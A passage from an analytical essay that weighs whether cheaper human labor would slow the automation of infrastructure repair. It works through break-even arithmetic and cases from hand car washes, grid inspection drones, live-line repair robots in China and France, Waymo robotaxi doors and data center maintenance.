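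Low pay was part of the hand washes' advantage, but several other things helped them compete:

- *Labor abuse.* Many workers earned less than the legal minimum. Some employers left hours unpaid or wrongly classed workers as self-employed, and some workers owed money to the people who had found them the job.
- *Tax evasion.* Many of the businesses ran on cash and left no record of the taxes due.
- *Cheap sites.* Closed petrol stations and pubs left behind paved plots on main roads.
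- *Quality.* Customers liked to watch the work, and people cleaned alloy wheels better than the machines did.

To illustrate how much the first two could matter, suppose a wash sells for £12, including £2 of sales tax, and takes half an hour of labor that would legally cost £10 an hour. An employer who pays £7 an hour instead saves £1.50 per wash, and one who also keeps the tax gains another £2. The total of £3.50 is more than a quarter of the price, before any saving on the site. A law-abiding competitor would save none of this, even if it hired from the same pool of workers.

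Lawbreaking may not be the whole explanation, however. The same study describes a leading supermarket that banned independent hand washes from its car parks, brought in a national chain to wash cars by hand under the supermarket's brand, and began winding down its contracts for mechanical washes. So hand washing appealed to at least one large company with a reputation to protect, though such a franchise does not guarantee that workers are paid properly.

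Little of this would help a repair crew keep its work. The owner of a substation needs people with training and insurance, and can't easily hire a cash-in-hand crew. Cheap sites such as disused pubs don't help either, because the equipment is already in place. But here too, buying a machine doesn't commit a firm to using it. If technicians became cheap enough, or did noticeably better work, an operator could leave its repair robots idle.

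### From the office to the repair crew

San applies the farm evidence to AI. If AI frees workers from their present jobs, labor becomes more plentiful or cheaper, and inventors have less reason to develop new labor-saving machines, which would slow further automation.

AI could lower pay in infrastructure work by replacing clerks, programmers and other office workers. Some of them would retrain as electricians or technicians, and young people who would once have gone into offices would choose a trade instead. Pay in the trades would then fall, so a repair robot would save its owner less. Pay could fall further because households that had lost an office salary would spend less on builders and plumbers, who might then look for work at power plants and data centers.

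The farm studies are relevant only to the last of these steps, and they show it in reverse, when workers left. They also give a reason to doubt the first step. After the braceros left, growers and state employment offices tried to recruit Americans to replace them and failed. Those jobs were hard, seasonal and badly paid, and a skilled trade is much more attractive. But the episode suggests that people who need work may not take whatever manual work is available.

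Training slows the process too. An American electrician usually spends four or five years as an apprentice, so an office worker who lost a job in 2027 and started training at once would qualify in 2031 or 2032. Server work takes less training, and newcomers guided by a system like HardwareDx could become useful much sooner. So pay would probably fall first in jobs like these, where AI supplies most of the expertise and the law requires no license.

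Licensing protects electricians from a sudden influx of competitors. It may also protect them from robots, if the rules require a qualified person to do the work or sign it off. People would then keep the job whatever they cost, as long as the law stayed the same.

Retirements and new construction also make a fall in pay less likely. Imagine a trade with a million workers, of whom 30,000 retire or leave each year. Over five years it needs 150,000 recruits to stay the same size. If new data centers and power lines raise demand for its work by 10%, it needs 250,000 recruits to keep wages where they were.

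To push wages down, recruits would have to exceed even that number, by a margin that depends on how readily employers hire more workers when pay falls. Clemens and colleagues cite a review of studies of hired farm workers in which a 1% fall in wages typically raised employment by 0.5%. If employers in this trade responded the same way, a workforce 10% larger than the trade needed would lower wages by about 17%. Building that workforce would take 360,000 recruits in five years, more than a third of the original workforce. This could happen if AI displaces millions of office workers, but a very large number of people would have to move into a single trade.

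For now, the shortage of data center technicians that Hale reported seems to encourage robot makers, much as the end of the bracero program encouraged inventors of farm machinery. But part of the demand for workers is temporary, because building a data center takes many more electricians than running one. A slowdown in construction would free experienced people for maintenance just when cheap labor might hold back automation.

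Wages may also be a poor guide to whether a larger supply of workers is slowing automation. In Clemens and colleagues' model, farmers can grow a crop by an old method that takes a lot of labor or by a newer one that takes less. While both are in use, a change in the number of workers changes how much land farmers give to each method but doesn't change the wage. They use this to explain why pay didn't rise when the braceros left. If the same holds when workers arrive, and some sites already use repair robots, an influx of technicians would lead firms to send people to more sites and order fewer robots, with little change in pay. Wages would fall only if more technicians arrived after people had taken over all the work.

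Cheap technicians would discourage the use of robots more than their invention. A company that makes general-purpose robots also sells to factories and warehouses, and in many countries, so the pay of one trade in one country has little influence on its plans. What inventors have learned also stays available, so a firm that stops using a robot when labor is cheap can order a better model when labor is scarce again.

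### How far wages would have to fall

Suppose a one-hour repair by a technician costs a firm $40 in wages and $20 in travel, insurance and supervision. If a robot's repair also costs $60, the firm has no reason to prefer either. If the full cost of the robot's repair then halves to $30, the technician can match it only if the wage falls to $10, a 75% cut, because the other $20 hasn't changed.

In general, if *w* is the wage and *v* is the other cost of using a person, the wage has to fall by the fraction

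(*w* + *v*)/(2*w*).

The necessary pay cut is 50% without overhead. When overhead (*v*) equals the wage (*w*), it is 100%, so the technician would have to work for nothing. At a data center, *v* can easily be many times *w* because it includes the cost of downtime while a technician travels.

The required wage cut is smaller if only the robot gets cheaper. If the machine accounts for half of the $60, and the rest goes on electricity, human supervision and failed attempts, halving the machine's price lowers the cost of the robot's repair to $45. The technician's wage then has to fall to $25, a cut of 37.5%. Lower wages would also reduce the cost of the people who supervise and rescue the robot, so the cut would have to be somewhat larger.

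In the earlier example, wages fell by 17% as the trade took on 360,000 recruits. The same fall here would reduce the technician's total cost from $60 to about $53, enough to offset only an 11% fall in the full cost of a robot repair. Even if the technician's wages halved, as American farm wages did in the early 1930s, the total would still be $40. If the cost of the robot repair halved a second time, to $15, it would be less than the technician's overhead alone.

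## Why is inspection automated before repair?

These comparisons assume that a robot can complete the repair. In most of today's infrastructure, machines can find many faults but people have to fix them. In the optical networks that carry internet traffic, for example, software raises alarms that help locate a fault. Field technicians then mend the fiber or replace the failed module, as *Toward Agentic Optical Networks* (2026) describes.

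Engineers had noticed this gap by 2017, when Friedrich, Csiszar and colleagues wrote *Efficient task and path planning for maintenance automation using a robot system* (posted in 2025). The paper noted that researchers had done far more to automate fault diagnosis than repair. *Maintenance automation* (2025) adds that engineers used repair robots mostly in places people cannot enter. In process plants, robots mainly did inspections, and when engineers used them for repairs, they programmed the movements by hand.

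### One repair, step by step

The bushing that failed at North Hyde is a good example of where the difficulty lies. If the substation's owner had acted on the 2018 oil sample and replaced it, the job would have gone roughly like this:

| Step | Replacing a transformer bushing | What the step takes |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Measure the moisture in the oil | Sensing |
| Diagnose | Judge whether the bushing will fail, and how soon | Data and judgment |
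| Reach | Bring a crew, a crane and a new bushing to the transformer | Movement around a crowded site |
| Isolate | Switch off the circuit, check that it is dead and earth it | Switching, handling, responsibility for safety |
| Open | Lower the oil level and undo the bolts | Force, and improvisation if a bolt has seized |
| Remove | Disconnect the lead and lift the bushing out | Force and fine control |
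| Replace | Lower the new bushing in, seal it and tighten the bolts evenly | Touch and controlled force |
| Test | Look for leaks and measure the insulation | Mostly sensing |
| Document | Record the work and the readings | Data |

Sensors and software can detect, diagnose and document, and can do much of the testing and part of the isolation. In Hunan, China, control-room staff can operate substation switches remotely, according to Hunan Daily (2026). But at North Hyde, engineers had to attach portable earth connections by hand, and somebody had to take responsibility for declaring the site safe. A mistake at that point can kill the next person who touches the equipment.

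To replace a bushing, a robot must complete all five steps, from reaching the transformer to fitting the new part. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, with no second attempts, it finishes the job only 77% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 95% of the time. A drone that photographs the same transformer has much less to get right. If the drone turns back halfway, the transformer is unaffected, but a robot that stops after removing the old bushing leaves the site without a working transformer until a crew arrives.

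Automating inspection also breaks even sooner than automating repair, because inspections are much more frequent. Suppose a utility inspects 10,000 poles a year and finds 100 that need one of ten kinds of repair. A drone would take 10,000 very similar sets of photographs, while a repair robot would do an average of only ten jobs of each kind.

### A missed fault and a botched repair

Suppose a drone inspects a line every three months and misses a certain kind of fault 20% of the time. The chance that it misses the same fault on three flights in a row is 0.2³, or 0.8%. This calculation works only if the fault develops slowly and each flight has an independent chance of catching it. A drone whose camera never points at the far side of an insulator will miss a crack there every time. But many faults leave time for a second inspection, as the one at North Hyde did. A false alarm does even less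 harm, since it may lead only to a closer examination.

A bad repair can cause the failure it was meant to prevent. Let *f* be the chance that a defective part fails if the owner leaves it alone, and *q* the chance that the repair itself causes an equally serious failure. The repair lowers the risk only if

*q* < *f*.

If a part has a 2% chance of failing without repair and a robot botches one repair in twenty, sending the robot more than doubles the risk. The same robot would be well worth sending to a part with a 50% chance of failing. So a mediocre repair robot can be useful in an emergency but harmful in routine maintenance, where most of the repeated work is.

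The damage may also stay hidden until the equipment is back in use. In June 1990 the windscreen of a British Airways jet blew out as the plane climbed away from Birmingham. A maintenance manager had recently replaced the windscreen, using 90 bolts, 84 of which were slightly too thin. A better final test can catch some errors like this, but only if it puts the same strain on the part as normal use.

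Human technicians make mistakes too, so to replace them a robot only has to be as reliable as they are, or so much faster that the time it saves outweighs its extra mistakes.

### Inspecting power lines

The electricity grid offers the best current comparison, because the same companies are trying to automate both inspection and repair. They have made a lot of progress on inspection. Hunan's drones patrol every line of 35 kilovolts and above without a pilot, following routes that staff have programmed. Hunan Daily reports that they are more than five times as efficient as inspection on foot. In the 500-kilovolt substations, robots, cameras and sensors watch the equipment, and software makes a preliminary diagnosis and passes anything unusual to the staff on duty.

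Automated inspection extends beyond one province. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reports that in May 2025 a Chinese official responsible for grid reliability described inspection with drones, robots and AI as routine. State Grid, which supplies electricity to more than 1.1 billion people in 26 Chinese provinces and regions, recorded over 1.9 million uses of its drone and substation inspection software, according to its annual social responsibility report, *社会责任报告* (2026). The company also says its software diagnoses outages on local networks with more than 96% accuracy, though a crew still has to go out to repair them.

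The French grid operator Enedis uses AI to check photographs of its 20-kilovolt lines for defects. Eurelectric reports that Enedis intends to extend the system to more kinds of defect, and that people had to label 30,000 photographs for it. Enedis had to pay for that labeling only once and can use the result on its whole network.

Some inspections need a robot that touches the equipment. To test the insulators on a 220-kilovolt tower, technicians used to climb up and check each disc by hand, which took over an hour. A robot now moves along the string of discs by itself, measures each one and sends the readings to an operator. The robot inspection takes nearly 50% less time, according to China Daily. That is a much smaller gain than the drones give. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) lists robots for many other awkward places, including snake robots for water and sewer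 pipes and caged drones for ventilation ducts. Each place seems to need its own type of robot, even just for looking or measuring.

### Working on live wires

Grid companies do many small repairs while the line carries current, so customers keep their power. Crews in Hunan do about 90,000 of these live-line jobs a year. The work is dangerous and tiring, which gives companies a reason to use robots even where wages are low.

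Attempts to use robots for work on live power lines go back to the 1980s, when engineers in Japan and the United States built arms that copied the movements of an operator close by. *Teleoperated Live-Line Distribution Working Robot Based on Human-Robot Shared Control* (2026) explains why robots still can't do this work alone. Sunlight on a shiny wire interferes with the depth cameras. Many wires are bent, so software that searches for straight lines misses them. Wind moves the wire by centimeters after the robot has located it. These problems matter less for a drone taking photographs, because a picture taken a few centimeters to one side is just as useful, while a clamp that closes that far off misses the wire.

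The solution in that paper is to let the operator and the robot steer together. The operator stands on the ground, sees what the robot's cameras see, and moves a handle that passes back the forces on the tool. The robot plans its own path toward a target, which the operator can choose with a mouse. The arm then goes to a weighted average of the two positions:

*x* = (1 − *α*)*R* + *αH*,

where *R* is the robot's planned position, *H* is the operator's, and *α* is the operator's share of control. On a real line the researchers set *α* to 0.3. If the operator's hand strays 10 millimeters from the planned path, the arm strays only 3.

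That makes the work easier when the robot is right and harder when it is wrong. If the cameras locate the wire 20 millimeters too far to the left, the operator has to aim about 47 millimeters to the right of the correct place to bring the arm there.

The researchers tried three values of *α* in 45 laboratory trials with three trained operators from their own team. The operators had to steer an arm around a water bottle and a metal column and stop within 5 millimeters of a target. Sharing control shortened the path and the time taken. A separate safety check freezes the arm if the operator's hand moves more than 6 millimeters in a fiftieth of a second, because a sudden jerk could make the arm hit the pole or cause a short circuit between two wires. In the test run shown, the check caught both of the operator's deliberate jerks and raised no false alarms in 13 seconds of normal movement, but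 two jerks are far too few to show how reliable it is.

The team then used the system on a live 10-kilovolt network to connect a branch wire to a main one. Such jobs make up about a fifth of live-line work on local networks. The robot strips the insulation with lasers, which takes about two minutes for a 12-centimeter section, and then clamps the wires together.

Recent jobs elsewhere in China follow a similar pattern. China Daily's *Live-line work robot debuts in Tianshui, Gansu* (2026) reports that in January 2026 an operator in Tianshui, in Gansu province, used a remotely controlled robot to strip a live wire and fit a grounding ring. It was the local company's first such job. In April another company did similar work in the province's highlands, where thin air exhausts human crews. CRI's *State Grid Gannan Power Supply Company* (2026) lists the steps: hold the wire, strip it, line up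 the ring and tighten the bolts. These rings are partly meant to make later maintenance safer, so the robots were partly preparing the lines for people to work on.

In a more demanding job in August 2025, a robot in Zhenjiang, near China's east coast, replaced a damaged insulator on a live 10-kilovolt line in 20 minutes. According to China Daily's *State Grid Zhenjiang Power Supply Company deploys robot for live-line repair* (2025), the robot can find the wires, plan its path and coordinate its two arms without help. The job involved reaching, removing and replacing, three of the hardest steps in the table. But successful jobs are more likely to be reported than failed ones, and we don't know how often the robot failed to finish a job, so we can't estimate *p*, the failure rate in the break-even calculation.

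### How many repair robots are there?

Sales figures give a rough idea of how far repair lags behind inspection. Yijiahe, a Chinese company, makes both kinds of robot for the grid. Its reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange about its accounts, *关于上海证券交易所对公司2025年年度报告信息披露监管问询函的回复公告* (2026), reports that it sold 471 inspection robots in 2023, 165 in 2024 and 239 in 2025. In the same years it sold 20, 43 and 91 operating robots, which handle equipment rather than just look at it.

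The 154 operating robots could not do the work of one province. If each did one job a day for 250 working days a year, they would do 38,500 jobs, less than half of Hunan's 90,000. The count leaves out robots made by other companies, but the shortfall is consistent with State Grid's report, which lists live-line robots among the technologies the company has yet to bring into large-scale use.

On the other hand, sales of operating robots more than quadrupled in two years. Each one cost about 13 times as much as an inspection robot in 2025, so Yijiahe earned around five times as much from operating robots as from inspection robots. Yijiahe also says that its live-line robot began by connecting and cutting wires on single circuits and can now connect double circuits, install surge protectors and set up a bypass as well.

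State Grid's purchasing plans follow the same pattern. The company intends to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026, according to unnamed sources cited in Li's *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout*. Of these, 5,000 are four-legged inspectors, 3,000 are two-armed robots for handling equipment and responding to faults, and 500 are humanoids for live-line work. The plan costs 6.8 billion yuan, or about $1 billion by Yang's conversion in the South China Morning Post. Inspectors make up most of the units, but the robots with arms account for 74% of equipment spending.

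If State Grid carries out this plan, the number of repair robots on China's grid will rise very quickly, but buying robots does not prove that they work well enough to replace a crew. Li also reports a target of more than 80% robot "penetration" in key regions by 2027. A utility could meet a target like that by giving every crew a robot to operate, so the target is weak evidence of how many people the work will need.

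Enedis has moved more cautiously. Its TST-Bot is a lift with two robotic arms in place of the crew's bucket, and a technician operates the arms from the ground. Engineers showed in 2021 that the idea could work, and the prototype passed its first tests on a training network in November 2024. E.DSO's *A Robot for Live Maintenance on MV Overhead Lines* (2025), from an association of European grid operators, lists four tasks for it: fitting bird guards, greasing switches, operating jumpers (short connecting wires) and installing temporary switches. Its developers estimate that these make up around half of live-line work. The robot can work in rain and in winds of up to 45 kilometers an hour, but not below freezing.

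Four Enedis crews were due to test the TST-Bot robot during 2025. In June 2026 the company was inviting bids to develop, supply and maintain the robots, according to Enedis' *Développement, fourniture et maintien en conditions opérationnelles de TST-Bot* (2026). The project had started about eight years earlier, and the robot still needs an operator.

### What a remote operator changes

Enedis expects the need for live-line work to grow as the energy system changes, and it has trouble hiring and keeping technicians. It does not present the TST-Bot as a way to employ fewer people. If a robot did the simple jobs, crews would have more time to put up poles and replace insulators. This resembles the focus mechanism in Gans and Goldfarb's model. But it is hard to say which jobs a robot can't do, because the robot in Zhenjiang replaced an insulator.

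A remotely operated robot makes the work safer but doesn't necessarily save any hours. If one operator controls one robot, the job still takes a person's full attention, and somebody still has to drive the lift to the pole and set it up. The robots start to save hours when they need help so rarely that one operator can look after several.

Enedis also hopes the robot will open the job to a wider range of people, since the work will take less physical effort. If more people can do the job, there is less upward pressure on pay. A remote-controlled robot could therefore keep people in repair work for longer, by making them cheaper and safer to employ. If the connection is good enough for the operator to work from another country, the robot would also weaken Lee's point that the person who does the last 1% of the work at a Chilean mine has to be in Chile.

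But remote control also produces the data a robot needs to learn the job. The shared-control system reads the position of the operator's hand fifty times a second and measures the force on the tool. A company that stores these measurements gets a detailed record of each repair, including the moments when the operator had to correct the robot. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, this kind of data lets machines take over the last tasks that people do.

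Nuclear sites have the longest experience of this kind of work because radiation keeps people away from damaged equipment, but they still need people to prepare and operate the machines. At JET, a fusion experiment near Oxford that shut down in 2023, operators in a control room replaced parts inside the reactor with a two-armed manipulator that let them feel the forces on its grippers. Decades of practice made this method dependable, but it still required operators. At Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese power station that melted down in 2011, the first attempt to retrieve melted fuel stopped before it had properly begun, in August 2024, because workers had mixed up the order of the pipes that push the retrieval device into the reactor. That November, operators brought out less than a gram of an estimated 880 tonnes.

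Some physical work on the grid is less delicate. In Liangshan, in southwest China, State Grid used a drone to place a robot on a high-voltage line, and the robot removed the ice. Ice can come off in pieces of any size, and the robot doesn't have to fit anything in its place. Jobs that only involve removing or cleaning something may well be automated sooner than jobs that require an exact fit.

### Chip factories and data centers

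Robots have less trouble fitting parts exactly when they work indoors. Lam Research, an American company that makes machines for chip factories, has built a robot called Dextro to maintain those machines. It presses replacement parts into place twice as accurately as people do, according to Plant Services' *Maintenance Mindset*. It also tightens the bolts that seal a vacuum chamber, a job engineers got wrong 5% of the time. A badly tightened bolt can change the temperature in the chamber and damage the machine and the chips.

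If that 5% applies to each bolt, an engineer who tightens a dozen has only a 54% chance of getting them all right. The robot does better work here, which matters in a business where one bad seal can be so expensive. Dextro also cleans the inside of the chamber without taking it apart, which avoids the work of opening and reassembling it and the mistakes that come with that. People who clean it by hand have to wear breathing equipment.

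Dextro has advantages that a robot on a power line lacks. It works in constant light with no wind, and Lam, which built it, also designed the equipment it repairs. Lam therefore knows the position of every bolt and how tight it should be. These advantages also limit what Dextro shows about repair in general. It does a short list of known jobs on one company's machines, which is much easier than finding out why a pump in the basement has started to leak.

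Data centers are similarly orderly, with level floors, good light and thousands of nearly identical machines. Their operators have still automated diagnosis first, as the HardwareDx system shows. A wrong diagnosis in that system usually means another attempt, while a technician who pulls the wrong cable may disconnect a working server.

How soon automated repair is likely to follow automated inspection therefore depends on the setting. Where the equipment is uniform and its maker supplies the robot, as in a chip factory, repair robots can already do particular jobs better than people. On outdoor lines, robots can do a growing number of standard jobs, mostly with an operator. Old sites full of one-off equipment will probably be automated last. This order complicates both sides of the dispute between Cotra and Lee, because the most valuable parts of the AI supply chain are among the easiest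 to automate, while the grid that powers them is among the hardest.

### Does better inspection leave less work for people?

If inspection gets cheaper and better, operators might need fewer repair workers, because they can fix a defect before it causes a breakdown. They might instead need more, because inspectors will find defects that nobody knew about. Which effect is larger depends on how many of the newly found defects need repair.

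Suppose *D* defects a year would cause a breakdown, and inspectors catch a share *a* of them in time. An emergency repair takes a crew *E* hours and a planned one takes *P* hours. Inspectors also report *H* harmless defects, which the crew repairs to be on the safe side. Inspection then reduces the crew's work if

*aD*(*E* − *P*) > *HP*.

Suppose a utility has 40 dangerous defects a year and catches 80% of them before they cause a breakdown. If an emergency repair takes 20 hours and a planned one takes 6, the early repairs save 448 hours. The crew saves time overall as long as it repairs no more than 74 harmless defects. If a better camera raises the share caught to 95%, it prevents six more breakdowns and saves another 84 hours, but repairing 14 more harmless defects would take just as long. So the first good inspection system is likely to reduce the crew's work, while later improvements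 could easily increase it. Those improvements may still be worthwhile, since preventing six blackouts matters more to the utility than 84 hours of labor.

In Hunan, the average customer's time without power fell by 43% between 2023 and 2025, while drones were taking over the patrols. Fewer and shorter outages should mean fewer emergency repairs. But the company was also doing more work on live lines and using software to send out crews faster. Both cut outages directly, so inspection can account for only part of the drop.

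State Grid's report shows the opposite effect. Before the winter, its staff checked the electrical safety of 147,000 customers in remote mountain areas, hospitals, care homes and similar places. The company also reports fixing 35,100 hazards. If these all came from the same checks, staff found about one hazard for every four customers, and each one added repair work. Robots that can enter pipes and ducts where no inspector has ever been will probably also add repair work at first, because the first survey of a neglected network finds many years of defects at once. After that, crews have to deal only with new defects.

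Automated inspection reduces the work of inspectors. If drones are five times as efficient, a utility could cover the same lines with a fifth of the inspectors, though it may prefer to inspect more often. Some of the inspectors it no longer needs could retrain for repair crews. Total human work might then fall while the number of repair workers rises, and a larger share of the remaining jobs would be physical. A fair test would compare the hours of repair crews on similar lines with and without drones, over enough years to clear the initial backlog of repairs.

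For now, other causes probably affect the demand for repair workers more. Live-line work is growing rapidly in China, and Enedis expects it to grow in France too. If a grid expands by half and better inspection cuts the repairs per kilometer by a fifth, its crews still have 20% more repairs to do.

Frequent inspection also lets the owner delay repairs. A defect caught early is unlikely to cause a failure soon, so by the rule above, only a very reliable repairer should touch it. If a drone passes every month, the owner can monitor the defect and send a crew when it gets worse, or never send one if the whole line is due for replacement. Waiting saves work only if somebody acts when action is needed, and at North Hyde nobody did.

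## Can infrastructure be redesigned so that it needs no human repair?

The robots on China's power lines do roughly what a line worker does. A firm can also remove a human task by changing the equipment so that the task is no longer needed. Once Tesla stopped using fiberglass mats, for example, it no longer needed a robot or a person to lay them.

Infrastructure owners have four main ways to reduce the need for human repair. They can motorize or simplify a part, replace whole modules, install spares and leave failed parts in place, or build new sites around robots. Timothy Lee's argument holds only if some odd jobs would still require people after owners had used all four.

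### A door that shuts itself

Waymo's Jaguars have doors without motors, and for safety the cars won't move while a door is open (Dnistran, 2025, *Waymo Ditched Drivers, But It’s Paying People To Close Robotaxi Doors*). If a passenger leaves a door ajar, somebody has to come and close it.

*Some Waymo riders are so lazy that gig workers are getting paid* (Gioino, 2026) describes what workers are paid to shut the doors of Waymo cars. The delivery company DoorDash offered a driver in Atlanta $6.25 to go to a car and another $5 to shut its door. In Los Angeles, workers have earned up to $24 through Honk, an app for tow-truck operators, but they can spend up to an hour looking for the car.

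A firm would put a motor in the door rather than build a robot to cross Atlanta and push it shut, because the motor is much simpler. The break-even rule gives the number of open doors that would justify the motor. Suppose motorized doors add $1,000 to the price of a car that works for five years. The motors pay for themselves after 89 avoided visits in Atlanta, where a visit costs $11.25, and after 42 in Los Angeles, where it costs $24. If a stranded car also loses $30 in fares while it waits, each open door costs $41.25 in Atlanta and $54 in Los Angeles, and the break-even points fall to 25 and 19.

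Waymo was providing over 450,000 paid trips a week in January 2026, according to its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) to California's regulator. Its fleet had nearly 4,000 cars by June, judging by the recall reported in Miller's (2026) *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. That is about 112 trips a week per car, or some 29,000 in five years. The motors would therefore pay for themselves if passengers left a door open more than about once in 1,200 trips at Atlanta's price, or once in 1,500 at the Los Angeles price.

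In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Waymo Is Getting DoorDashers to Close Doors on Self Driving Cars*, Waymo and DoorDash call an open door a "rare event" but give no rate. If a door were left open once in 5,000 trips, each car would need about six visits in five years, and the motors would have to cost less than about $320 to save money. Motors can also break, and if each car's doors needed one $300 repair in five years, the break-even point in Los Angeles would rise from 19 visits to 25.

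The companies said future vehicles should close their own doors but gave no date, according to Min in *Waymo turns to humans to close robotaxi doors to keep vehicles moving*. The first of those vehicles is the Ojai, an electric van that Waymo opened to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August 2026 (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). Its doors have buttons instead of the Jaguar's handles, and Waymo compares them to elevator doors in *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026). Dnistran described the prototype's doors as automatic. The hardware seems to allow the doors to shut behind a passenger who walks away, but neither Waymo's announcement nor its filing confirms that they do.

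Even if Ojais can shut their own doors, most of Waymo's cars still need a passenger to do it. Only about 300 Ojais were in commercial service in August, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets*, which is less than a tenth of the fleet. The ordinary version of a third model, Hyundai's Ioniq 5, has no automatic doors, but Waymo (2024) announced that its own cars would come with power doors.

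A motor doesn't solve every problem with a door, either, since a seat belt can still get in the way. Cesar Marenco, who owns a towing company near Los Angeles, told the Washington Post that he once freed a robotaxi by removing a seat belt caught in its rear door.

If equipment can work without a part, removing the part is better than motorizing it. *Waymo Launches Spacious Ojai Robotaxi in Major Cities* (Lee and Jetha, 2026) reports that the Ojai has 13 cameras and four lidars (laser sensors that measure distance), while the Jaguar has 29 cameras and five lidars. Counting radars, the Ojai has 23 sensors and the Jaguar has 40. If each sensor had a 1% chance of failing in a year, the chance that a car lost at least one would fall from 33% to 21%. A Waymo spokesperson told Lee and Jetha that the smaller set is also more capable.

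Data centers have parts that exist only for people, such as the indicator lights on servers. Meta is testing a wheeled robot that looks for failed equipment, but its camera can't tell red lights from green ones, according to the technology site tbreak. Meta could buy a better camera, or it could have every server report what its light shows over the network, so that no person or robot would need to look at it.

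### Replacing the whole module

Some necessary parts will eventually fail. In a data center, one of the most awkward is the transceiver, a finger-sized plug that converts electrical signals into light for an optical cable. Researchers at Microsoft have built a system in which one robot arm clears loose cables out of the way and a second arm inserts a transceiver. It has completed the job in experiments with real equipment, but the cables hang differently each time, so the robot has to solve a new problem on every job.

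The alternative is to remove the whole server or rack. Meta has tested motorized carts that move loaded racks weighing up to 1,500 kilograms, according to TechRadar's *Facebook is trialing robots that can autonomously move massive computer racks*. A robot that exchanges a server makes the same few movements whatever has failed inside. For servers like those in the HardwareDx system, one standard swap could replace a hundred kinds of repair, so every failure would count toward the same break-even point.

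This requires the operator to own spare servers. Suppose a site has 10,000 servers, 5% of them fail each year, and a failed one takes four weeks to go to a workshop and come back. On average, 500 × 4/52, or about 38, are away at any time. Spares to cover them cost less than $400,000 if a server costs $10,000, but more than $11 million if it is an AI server costing $300,000.

Larger modules are easier for a robot to handle, but replacing them wastes more working equipment. If a robot removes a rack of ten servers every time one fails, nine working servers go with it. About 385 servers would then be out of service at any time, tying up $115 million at $300,000 per server. Expensive AI equipment will therefore probably need fairly small modules, with connectors that a robot can find and release.

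Satellite operators have gone furthest in replacing equipment instead of repairing it. Astronauts visited the Hubble Space Telescope five times between 1993 and 2009 to repair and improve it, which was worthwhile because the telescope had cost billions of dollars. By contrast, SpaceX designs its Starlink internet satellites to last about five years without a repair visit, then lets them burn up in the atmosphere and launches new ones. A network of 10,000 such satellites needs about 2,000 replacements a year, or between five and six a day. This method suits satellites unusually well because dead ones burn up, whereas somebody has to bring a crane to remove a dead transformer.

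### Leaving failures in place

If a site has enough spare equipment, its owner can ignore failures for years. Microsoft tried this in Project Natick. In 2018 it sealed servers in a steel vessel filled with dry nitrogen and sank it off Scotland's Orkney Islands, where no technician could reach them. When Microsoft raised the vessel in 2020, six of the 855 servers (0.7%) had failed, versus eight of 135 (5.9%) in a comparison group on land.

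The team suspected that the parts failed less often underwater because nitrogen corroded them less than ordinary air would have and because nobody was there to bump into them. If so, making ordinary data centers habitable for repair workers causes some of the failures those workers fix. The advantage is uncertain because there were few failures. With four failures on land instead of eight, the underwater failure rate would have been about a quarter of the rate on land instead of about an eighth.

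If both rates stayed constant for six years, an operator that wanted 1,000 working servers at the end and made no repairs would have to install about 1,020 in the vessel or 1,200 on land. At $10,000 per server, the spares would cost about $210,000 in the vessel and $2 million on land. Repairing the servers on land instead would take about 180 repairs over the six years. At $300 per visit and $1,000 for parts, these would cost about $230,000.

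At these prices, leaving failed servers in place makes no financial sense in an ordinary data center, because a server costs far more than a technician's visit. It becomes competitive only in the sealed vessel, where failures are rare, and the small saving has to cover the cost of the vessel. Microsoft said in 2024 that it was not building underwater data centers. A sealed room on land might provide some of the same benefit at a lower cost.

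AI chips are a harder case because they are expensive and run close to their limits. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faults in the chips or their main memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had permanently disabled a chip, Meta would at that rate have lost 9% of them in a year and 38% in five years. Many of these chips probably worked again after a restart, so the real loss would be smaller. But an operator would hesitate to leave even a tenth of its most expensive equipment broken.

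### Sites built for robots

Most of the difficulty for Microsoft's transceiver robot comes from cables that were arranged for human technicians. Engineers call adding automation to a working site brownfield automation, and building it into a new site greenfield automation. Microsoft's Project Silica is a greenfield example. It stores data in pieces of glass that can last for thousands of years, and autonomous robots carry the glass between the machines that write, store and read it. The library was built for these robots, and they handle only one kind of object.

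Meta's current trials are closer to the brownfield kind. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) lists machines from three suppliers that swap network cables, restart servers, reseat hardware and cut power to equipment. People still supervise the more delicate work. In a new building, Meta could fix the cables in rigid trays, put every connector at a known position and control the power with remote switches. The robots would then have far less to do.

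The wages saved limit what a design that needs no human repair is worth. The Ashburn data center where James Waddy works has about 50 staff. If each employee costs $100,000 a year and a new design could replace all of them for 20 years, the saving is worth about $62 million today at an interest rate of 5%. If the building and equipment cost $1 billion, the owner could pay about 6% more for the new design. A design that removed only half the jobs would be worth half as much, unless it also shortened outages.

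A chip factory has more to gain than a substation because maintenance mistakes cost it more. Lam, which makes the Dextro robot, can also change the bolts on its own machines to suit the robot. A substation's owner usually buys from many manufacturers and would have to persuade them to agree on a standard.

### Damage that nobody planned for

Designers can prepare a site for the faults they expect, but unexpected faults may still need people. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out many of the city's traffic lights. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sometimes stopped and sent remote staff a request for confirmation, and there were so many requests at once that the replies came late. Cars blocked the streets, and some had to be towed. Impatient passengers had left the doors of some cars open, and a better door would have helped only with those cars.

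The Ojai still had such problems. On Lee and Jetha's test ride, it paused twice to contact support and never reached its destination. In its filing, which covers both models, Waymo keeps its roadside crews and outside tow services. People also still clean the cars, as Kalmowitz (2026) notes in *Waymo Riders Are Falling Asleep, Finding Trash, Giving Birth*.

Damage can disable the features that make a site suitable for robots. Corrosion can seize a quick-release connector, and a flood can bend the repair robot's rail. If the aisles are too narrow for people, a jammed robot may block the only way in. Spares don't help if one event destroys them all, as when a storm brings down two power lines on the same route. Building the second line on a different route reduces that risk, but costs much more than adding a server to a rack.

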